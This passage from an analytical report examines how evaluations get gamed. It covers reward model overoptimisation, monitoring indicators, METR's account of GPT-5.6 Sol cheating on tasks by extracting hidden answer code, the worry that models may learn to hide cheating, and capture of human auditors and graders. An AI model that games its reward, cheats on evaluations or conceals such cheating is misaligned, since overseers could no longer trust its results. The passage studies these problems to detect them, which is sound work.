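If a judge's errors are only random noise of the kind in this example, true quality keeps rising with the judge's score, but more slowly. Such noise can't explain a fall in true quality while the judge's score climbs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this pattern, which they called overoptimisation, under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models.

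They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. When they selected the best of n answers, the true reward followed

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 2.1 at d = 3, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls to zero at d = 10, while the judge's score keeps rising.

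A peak at d = 5 is only an illustration, since a developer would have to choose among about 200 billion answers to get there. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, or d of about 3.2. But with β = 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. They chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and predicted the results for up to 60,000 in advance. A developer could similarly fit the curve using relatively few answers and stop before the peak, which few other warning signals would allow. The stopping point would apply only to the method used to fit the curve, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain and follows a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d).

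Later research found that the problem extends beyond reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rubrics, on questions unlike those in training. In its medical test, the judge's score and the true score rose together until about step 240, when the true score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the true score had fallen, while the judge's score had reached 72%. The gap was already 29 points at the peak, so an alarm set at 25 points would have gone off while the model was still improving. The true score's change of direction was therefore a better signal than the size of the gap.

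Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the judge. In their simplified model, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons that trained the judge, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the second term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Extra data helps only slowly. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit from the data by about 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward.

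A developer knows K and M from its own records, so it could use this limit as a warning before measuring any true quality. But it would have to guess p, and staying below the limit guarantees nothing. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes a judge that scored programs by their surface features and syntax, while the true reward came from running them. As the judge's score rose from 0.442 to 0.615, the true reward rose to a peak of 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. By then the KL divergence was 1.35, which puts d at about 1.2, far below any of the peaks in the example.

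Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers before training is not enough to show how well it will work once a model trains against it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict consistently do better on such tests than judges that answer at once, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a model trains against them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats a judge's accuracy and the quality of the model it helps to train as separate quantities, a distinction it credits to earlier work. Retraining the judge on the model's newer outputs helps. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimisation shrank with each round of retraining, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

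### Correlation and the regret gap

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested two running indicators on a deliberately flawed judge. They trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but never for being right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, the level of guessing, to 7%, almost entirely because responses lacked a properly formatted answer. The responses had grown to a fixed length limit, which may simply have cut off the answer at the end.

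They also logged whether each training answer was correct, without rewarding it, and calculated:

- the rolling correlation between the judge's score and the true reward over a moving window of 128, which should be near 1 for a good judge and drift towards 0 or below when a model games it;
- the regret gap, which is the rise in the judge's score since the start minus α times the rise in the true reward.

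The α in the regret gap, which is different from the α in Gao and colleagues' formula, converts true reward into the judge's units. Sahoo and Shenk estimated it from the first tenth of training by dividing the covariance of the judge's score and the true reward by the variance of the true reward.

By the end of training the correlation was −0.02 and the regret gap was about 1.1. Both are correct signs of a bad judge, but they would have given poor early warning. The correlation stayed around zero for the whole run, so it never showed when the problem got worse. Calculating the regret gap requires assuming that the two scores move together during the first tenth of training. But accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, so the run was already failing during this baseline period. It would be safer to set α using earlier runs that people had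 checked by other means. Sahoo and Shenk also tested only one model with one random seed.

The correlation between a judge's scores and true quality can fall even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose the score is true quality plus a random error, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then about 0.71. If training makes the answers more alike and the standard deviation of true quality drops to 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.45. Something similar probably happened in the legal experiment, where most responses ended up about equally long and most earned a true reward of zero because they contained no answer. To avoid mistaking this for a worse judge, an observer can plot the two standard deviations next to the correlation and track how much the judge's score rises for each extra point of true quality, a slope that stays at 1 in this example.

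### Other indicators and how far anyone has tested them

An average can hide a judge's failures for one group of users. Companies have the same problem when they test a change to a website and use early clicks to predict a long-term result such as sales. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) calls a group of users "fragile" in a given test if the early measure for that group moves in the opposite direction from the long-term result for all users. The fragility rate, which is the share of all combinations of group and test that are fragile, was 13% for an advertising dataset and 68% for a video service. The video data covered only about 7,000 users, against 14 million records for advertising, so chance variation in small groups may explain some of the difference.

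The rate can overstate a judge's errors. If a change harms new users but helps everyone else, an early measure that correctly shows the harm counts as fragile. Amudala accepts this because a company usually makes one decision for all its users. The test of the method is also weak. Across 80 simulated experiments, a company using the best early measure would have approved all 80 changes, and one using the long-term result would have approved 79. Approving every change without looking at any data would have done equally well, so the reported 98.4% agreement doesn't show that the early measure can detect a bad change.

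Another proposal estimates how vulnerable a scoring rule is to gaming before it is used. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Its manipulability index is the largest gain in measured score that one participant can get per unit of harm to the model's real performance, if the others don't change their behaviour. Its "price of gaming" is the real performance lost when a given share of participants game the score. A designer could use both to compare scoring rules, provided somebody can measure real performance and list the tricks participants might try. Kim and colleagues tested the indices in a simulator and on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing images. The tests support the calculations, but they can't show how well the indices would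 work with real participants who invent new tricks.

Qualixar OS, a program for running teams of AI agents, has alarms of this kind built in. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes four that should catch agents gaming its language-model judges:

- the entropy of several judges' scores, a measure of how spread out they are, falls below 0.3;
- stated confidence differs from observed accuracy by more than 0.15 over 50 evaluations;
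- scores rise more than 1.5 times as fast as the system's own reward model predicts;
- redesigned teams of agents converge on a few types that please the judges.

Bhardwaj says he set the thresholds conservatively to limit false alarms, but his evaluation reports no test of whether the alarms detect gaming or how often they are false. The first alarm also seems to be reversed. He writes that entropy drops when judges disagree, but disagreement raises it. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when three judges agree and about 0.64 when they split two to one, so the alarm would sound when the judges agreed.

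A separate Qualixar alarm compares a judge's current scores with its earlier ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and goes off above 0.877. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so the alarm would never go off; with base-2 logarithms, the limit is 1, so it would go off only when the old and new scores barely overlapped. Bhardwaj took the threshold from an earlier system that had been through 18,000 agent sessions, but it may mean little when used for a new purpose.

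*EvalStop* (2026) comes closest to reporting the rates needed to judge a warning signal. It compares methods for halting training when a model is gaming its reward. Halting when the training loss stopped improving caught only 38.3% of the runs with gaming and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. EvalStop's own detector, which uses a separate evaluation score, stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct. These are the developers' own results and would need independent replication on other training runs, but they support the idea that an independent measure is better than a by-product of training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* also supports this idea, since a statistic meant to track its judge's drift had almost no relationship with the actual gap across 15 updates of the judge.

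Most of these indicators need some measure of true quality, and if that were easy to get, the developer would train on it. Checking a sample of outputs can be enough. Suppose people check 400 outputs at each of two points in training, and the share they find correct falls from 70% to 60%. The fall is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 outputs at each point, the same fall would be only 1.5 times its standard error. This back-check stays independent only if the developer never uses its results as a reward. The people doing it can also be wrong, especially about long technical answers that merely look convincing.

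### Judges that favour longer or familiar answers

Length is the easiest symptom to monitor, because words can be counted without checking whether the text is true. Three experiments from 2026 show why length is unreliable. One of them, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, against a judge that checked whether the cited features were sufficient. The model learned to cite too many. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered, which made the list trivially sufficient.

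| Experiment | Length of the outputs | True result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions, Sahoo and Shenk | Rose from 107 to 193 words on average | Accuracy fell from 50% to 7% |
| Programs, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* | Collapsed to about 17 tokens | Reward fell from a peak of 0.617 to 0.063 |
| Explanations, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Stayed unremarkable | Reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 |

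A rule that flagged lengthening answers would have caught only the first run. In the third run, the judge gave a final score of 0.940, and the number of cited features had diverged from the other runs within the first third of training. That divergence would have been a good early signal, but only for someone who already knew to count features. Removing the reward for length does not solve the problem either. In the 2024 study of direct training methods, a length correction did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A developer could test a judge for length bias directly by padding good answers with empty sentences and checking whether their scores rise.

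Language-model judges also tend to favour their own answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work which found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing to some extent, and that the models better at recognising it favoured it more. This matters most when a developer uses its own model to judge its own products. The result resembles the in-group favouritism Kwak describes among regulators, though it comes from similar training rather than friendship.

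*Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a higher score for a related model may be deserved. It has every judge score every family of models, which helps to separate favouritism from quality. In an invented example, judge A gives an average of 80 to models from its own family and 70 to those from family B. Judge B gives family A 74 and its own family 72. Both judges rate family A higher, by 10 and 2 points. If they favour their own families equally, family A is really 6 points better and each judge adds 4 points of favouritism. If that 4 rises from one version of a judge to the next, the developer has a warning, though the figure doesn't show which judge has changed.

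*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares a judge's scores with those of three reference models. This is simpler, but the reference models may share the judge's bias, since *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models that work similarly to themselves. Using questions with answers that a computer can check avoids the problem, but leaves out essays, advice and most of the other work people want a language-model judge for.

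### A headline that depends on the scoring rule

An evaluator can get another signal by scoring the same results under several rules. METR (2026) did this in June when measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The length of each software task is the time it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that relates this length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

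GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
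|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. If a model never cheated, all three rules would give the same figure, so this ratio could serve as a signal for any evaluation with a list of suspect attempts. The evaluator can calculate it as soon as the results are in, without a separate measure of true ability. A large ratio doesn't always mean a lot of cheating, though. Throwing out the suspect attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, so a few attempts could change the estimate a lot. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

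The ratio is not a sign that METR itself was captured or fixated on its metric. METR's time horizons are among the most quoted numbers in AI, yet it published all three estimates and considered none of them a robust measurement. An evaluator influenced by a developer, or attached to its headline number, would have had good reason to publish only the figure that suited it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Readers of other evaluations could ask for the same three figures.

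The signal works only for cheating that the evaluator detects. Undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule, so a model that hid its cheating perfectly would produce three identical estimates. METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

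## The argument that watched signals get gamed

Sceptics object to relying on a spike at a pass mark, though they accept that it can be revealing while nobody is looking for one. Once an evaluator can lose contracts or accreditation over a signal, the signal becomes a target, and Campbell's law applies to it as it does to a test score. An institute that knows about bunching tests can give its doubtful passes 73 instead of 70. If outsiders count how often it softens its drafts, it can agree the wording by telephone before anyone writes one. A captured evaluator has more reason to do this than an honest one, so a well-known signal may end up flagging mostly honest evaluators.

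A promise to use the signal only as a prompt for questions may not last. Manheim's example is the phonics check, a British reading test for young pupils. Researchers found it useful for spotting children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. Setting a limit can backfire too. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to get as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim thinks crews may now be more overworked than before. By the same logic, the EU's 15% threshold for an auditor's fees from one client could encourage auditors to keep those fees at 14%.

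### Who monitors the monitor

An organization that monitors an evaluator can fail in the same ways as the evaluator. It needs funding, access and some measure of its own work, and each gives somebody influence over it. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would probably have to recruit from the same small field as the auditors it supervised. Another monitor above it would have the same problem.

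*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that as auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's internal controls instead of its actual work. Organisations responded by producing things that auditors could check. Some had a compliance office deal with the auditors and carried on as before, while in others the audit's demands came to determine how the work was done. When an audit missed a scandal, people usually called for more auditing. Muller describes a similar escalation with metrics, in which organisations try to stop gaming by adding "a cascade of rules" that slows everyone down.

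The drawback is real, but a second layer of checkers is still useful even though those checkers may need checking too. Suppose 10% of evaluators and 10% of back-checkers are captured. If the two are independent, both fail in only 1% of cases. If the same company pays both, and half of the captured evaluators have a captured back-checker, both fail in 5%. A second checker therefore helps most when it depends on different people from the first. The regress also stops wherever outsiders can repeat a measurement themselves.

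### A breaking point that nobody can find in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a mathematical version of the sceptics' case. They write about training AI models, but the reasoning would apply to any proxy under pressure:

1. Training never produces a model that fully meets its objective, because the model's capacity, data and computing time are all limited.
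2. The objective is itself a proxy, because nobody can write human intentions down as an exact formula.
3. The effect of pushing hard on a proxy depends on how common its extreme errors are, compared with extreme differences in true quality. If extreme errors are rarer, more pushing still helps. If they are more common, the gains fade, and in the worst case true quality falls as the score rises.
4. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know in advance how common the extreme errors are.

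They conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, so developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems.

An invented example shows why it is hard to find the point where selecting the top scorer from a larger group starts to give worse results. Suppose a product's score equals its true quality, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except that a fault adds 10 points to one score in 1,000. The top scorer among 10 products has an expected true quality of about 1.5, and among 100 products about 2.3. Among 1,000 it drops to about 1.4, because the top score is now usually a faulty one. A careful check of 100 products beforehand would have had a 90% chance of finding no fault.

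It is hard to dispute that training is imperfect and that objectives are proxies, but this shows only that a gap exists, not that it is large. The claim about extreme errors rests on results proved only for specific families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. The last step is the weakest, because people can often recognise quality without a formula for it and so can measure it on a sample. Gao and colleagues used the behaviour of true reward under lighter optimisation to predict its behaviour under heavy optimisation, although their "true" reward was itself a model. The argument holds best for rare, severe errors, which a sample is likely to miss.

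As a remedy, they suggest restricting what the model can represent, or stopping the optimisation early to leave a safety margin. But nobody can tell how large that margin is without knowing where the breaking point is.

The argument is also weaker against monitoring human evaluators. An observer doesn't need to predict when a signal will stop working, as long as regular back-checks reveal the failure soon afterwards. The delay in detection is tolerable if the harm is reversible, but Maier and colleagues fear an irreversible loss of control over AI systems. A testing institute also tries far fewer ways around a signal than a training run does, although its staff can read the rule and find a loophole without trial and error.

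### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

The best-known evidence that watching can backfire concerns disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins and 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and the experimenters told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

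| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who were warned seemed to discount the advice more, though not significantly, and their errors grew. Their earnings fell, but the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The result is also complicated because people tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth.

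A second experiment in the dissertation avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which ranged from $175,000 to about $200,000. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested prices about $52,000 above theirs. The warning led estimators to discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice had risen by about $19,000. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a statistically significant drop.

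In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why advisers behave like this. They may exaggerate strategically, because they expect the person they are advising to discount what they say. They may also feel that the warning gives them moral permission to mislead.

Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting evidence on how far this applies elsewhere. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) cites some suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has argued this side since his dissertation, so work by other teams is useful. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations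 to protect. They also warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain does expect disclosure to help experienced people who meet such conflicts repeatedly, such as institutional investors. Regulators who read many evaluations might be in that position, but most of the public is not.

The disclosed conflicts in these experiments were real, and advisers who had one exaggerated far more than those who didn't, so the experiments don't show that the signal stopped working. But estimators could only guess how much to subtract for the exaggeration. A regulator that learns of an evaluator's conflict can order a back-check instead of guessing. If nobody will order one, publishing the conflict may do more harm than good.

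### Remedies that do not rely on signals

Many sceptics would rather remove the motive or opportunity for distortion than watch for signs of it. Some of their remedies change the evaluator's relationship with the evaluated party:

- Under random assignment, a central body draws each evaluator by lot from a list of qualified ones. Lenient evaluators then get no extra work, and a company cannot replace a strict one. The list has to be fairly long, because a company could court all the evaluators if only three were able to test its models.
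- Under pooled payment, companies pay into a common fund, which pays evaluators a fixed fee. No single company can then use the fee as a reward or threat, but the companies could still press for leniency together if they controlled the fund.
- Under rotation, an evaluator leaves after a fixed term, before it has absorbed too much of the company's outlook. It also knows that a successor will see its work.

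An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment and pooled payment in combination with back-checks.

Other remedies make the measure harder to game by keeping it secret. Evaluators who don't know how a reviewer will judge them do best to pursue the goal itself, if they understand it. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what earns rewards, and that managers have a reason to leak the measure if their own performance depends on the results. A secret measure therefore works best if it is used once and then replaced.

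A reviewer can also choose among known measures at random. Suppose it could examine any of ten parts of an evaluator's work and picks two at random after the evaluator has finished. An evaluator that always neglects one part has a 20% chance of being caught at each review and a 67% chance over five reviews. Using more measures at once can also help, but not if the same trick defeats them all. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop a school that cheats on tests.

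Manheim's most unusual suggestion is to settle part of the measure after the work is done. A reviewer might set the weights at that point, or drop a measure that somebody had obviously gamed. This delays feedback, can look unfair and lets whoever chooses the weights do favours. Manheim would limit the choice to part of the measure, explain the procedure beforehand and give the decision to someone not directly involved. The reviewer could also commit in advance to a random draw.

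### The New York Regents exams

Another remedy is to take the grading away from people with a stake in the result, as New York did with its Regents exams. Pupils have to pass several of these exams to graduate from high school, and their own schools' teachers used to do the grading. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. The scores bunched at the important marks of 55 and 65. Teachers apparently raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or 6% of all exams. Scores on tests for the city's younger pupils, which the state graded centrally, showed no such bunching.

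The rules had made this easy by requiring schools to re-score maths and science exams with marks between 60 and 64. The state banned re-scoring in May 2011. In June 2012, about half of the city's high schools tried central grading, in which teachers from other schools marked the exams, and by June 2013 all of them used it. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

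| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central grading in trial schools only | 0.4% (could be chance) | 12.3% |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

The 2012 comparison is the most convincing, because the two groups of schools were similar and their students took the exams in the same month. It can't show whether central grading would have been enough by itself, since the ban on re-scoring already applied everywhere.

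The case only partly fits Campbell's law. Teachers raised 60% of the scores that fell just short before the federal and city governments began to hold schools accountable for results, and 42% afterwards. Schools that had missed their federal targets manipulated scores about as often as those that had met them, and an experiment with staff bonuses did not increase the practice. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. However, manipulation at the 55 mark declined as that mark became less important for graduation, which is consistent with Campbell's law. A raised score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for an advanced diploma.

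The exams also provide some evidence on rotating graders. Manipulation in a subject tended to persist from one three-year period to the next if the same teachers stayed, but past manipulation barely predicted later manipulation if they had all left. Manipulation was common in every school, though, so rotating graders within a school might have spread it more evenly without ending it.

A signal prompted the Regents reforms, though sceptics can fairly claim them as a success for redesign. Dee, Jacob and McCrary analysed the problem in *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations*, a draft dated 1 February 2011. The next day The Wall Street Journal published an exposé based on state-wide exam data, and the ban on re-scoring followed three months later. A state official admitted that the education department had known about the odd pattern of scores for some time, so the signal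 had little effect until it became public.

The researchers then used the spike to test the reforms. They had some stake in the result because, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, they had proposed both changes themselves in 2011. First-attempt pass rates among pupils who scored near 65 fell by about 27 percentage points. If teachers had simply learned to hide the manipulation by pushing scores well past the pass mark, those pupils would still have passed. Schools outside the trial still had a visible spike in June 2012, 16 months after the newspapers had explained how to spot it.

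### What each signal costs to fake

The best reply to the sceptics is that some signals are much harder to fake than others. The Regents exams offer some direct evidence. A teacher can raise an essay mark by judging it more generously, but raising a multiple-choice mark means changing a pupil's answer. An entirely multiple-choice chemistry exam from June 2001 still had jumps at the pass marks, but much smaller ones than similar exams with written answers.

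Nobody has measured the cost of faking every signal, so the order in this table, from cheapest to most expensive, is a judgement.

| Signal | Cheapest way to fake it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest form | Word it narrowly, or rearrange the tie so the form doesn't cover it | Very low |
| Evaluator's own records of scope, drafts and objections | Leave out awkward entries | Low, but higher if many staff know the truth |
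| Patterns in published findings | Move altered results away from the pass mark | Low for a simple bunching test, moderate for a combination of tests |
| Fees and contracts in audited accounts | Replace fees with favours that the accounts omit | Moderate |
| Comparison with an independent second measure | Influence the people who make the second measurement | High |
| Surprise back-check | Corrupt the back-checker or learn which findings it will choose | Highest |

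Disclosure forms are the easiest to game because the evaluator fills them in itself. Cain argues that people may even go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that require disclosure. Internal records are slightly harder to falsify, since a colleague may contradict them. Patterns in findings rank in the middle because how easily an evaluator can disguise them depends on how much it knows about the test. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, for example, cheating was harder to detect when the altered answers were scattered through the exam. Faking audited accounts would usually require help from outside the evaluator.

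Back-checks come last because the easiest way to pass one is usually to get the original finding right, which is the result everyone wants. This makes them the main exception to the sceptics' rule, but only when evaluators can't predict which findings will be checked. If they know that a back-check will cover only the first ten findings in a report, they can take care over those and neglect the rest.

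The same order applies to automated judges, where answer length is easy to fake and human checks on a random sample are harder to fake. But if a developer picks the training run that does best on those checks, they become another target, even if it never trains on them.

Cheap signals can still help a regulator decide where to send expensive checks, but evaluators must not be able to avoid back-checks by showing no warning signs. A regulator that could afford 20 back-checks a year might use 15 on evaluators with warning signs and the other five on evaluators chosen at random from those without any.

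## Whether an evaluator's ties predict distorted findings

A regulator that directs most of its back-checks at evaluators with close ties to a company assumes that those evaluators distort their findings more often than others do. If so, ties are the earliest signal available, but otherwise most of the checks go to sound evaluators. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in western India, where researchers changed auditors' ties to companies and then measured the pollution again.

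### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

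Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants, mostly textile factories, that had to file such audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new arrangement, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new arrangement had four parts:

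- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), while the other plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

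Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old arrangement, so the researchers could check the accuracy of auditors' readings in both groups. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
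| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old arrangement, about 44% of readings were really over the limit, so auditors apparently hid around two-thirds of the violations. They also tended to report figures just inside the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, and the back-checks put only 19% there. If factories had aimed to stay just inside the limit, or if a friendly regulator had set the limit at what they already emitted, the back-checks would have bunched there too, so neither explains the auditors' figures.

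About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year. The share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for which kinds of plant failed to file barely changed the results on false compliance.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new arrangement than at one under the old. The distortion therefore depended on the relationship between auditor and plant, and the improvement could not have come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Anyone using ties as a signal should rate each pairing of evaluator and company, because an evaluator can be strict with one client and lenient with another.

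More honest reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

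### Payment or checking

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and who checked the work, all at the same plants. Auditors might have become more truthful because plants could no longer dismiss them, because the fee now covered the cost of taking measurements, or because they feared the colleges' back-checks. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change alone, so they could not separate these causes. They also doubted that some of the changes would work without the others. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could pay its auditor on the side, and without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract more business.

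Two findings hint at which parts of the new arrangement mattered, and both concern checking. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement had been falling through the first year, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. At plants under the old arrangement, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit. Neither finding is experimental evidence, because the researchers did not randomize the bonus's timing or these visits for this purpose. Still, auditors paid by the plants might have been fairly honest if someone had checked them often enough.

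The experiment also provides less evidence about warning signals than its dramatic results suggest. Every plant under the old arrangement chose and paid its auditor, so a regulator could infer from this tie that the whole system was at risk, but not which of those audits were false.

The price of an audit might have been more informative. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, yet plants and auditors said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. An auditor who charges less than the measurements cost probably isn't taking all of them, and a regulator could notice the low price before the report arrived. The equivalent in AI would be a fee too low or a deadline too short for the tests the evaluator has promised.

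### Evidence from other industries

Two studies of credit ratings each look at one kind of tie. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) follows analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors.

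*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers vehicle exhaust inspections in New York State, where drivers choose among private stations. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) compared research sponsored by drug and device manufacturers with other research in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies.

The main evidence on the other side is *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), which traces the careers of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Studies of financial auditors have mixed results. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) and Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined the fees auditors earned from clients for non-audit services. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) examined how long an audit firm had served a client, and Carey and Simnett (2006)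 examined how long the same audit partner had.

| Study | Tie | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Later job at the rated company | Compared with other agencies' ratings of the same company over time | Inflated ratings for the future employer, but not for other companies |
| Strobl and Xia | Fee from the rated company | Two agencies with different payers | Ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake |
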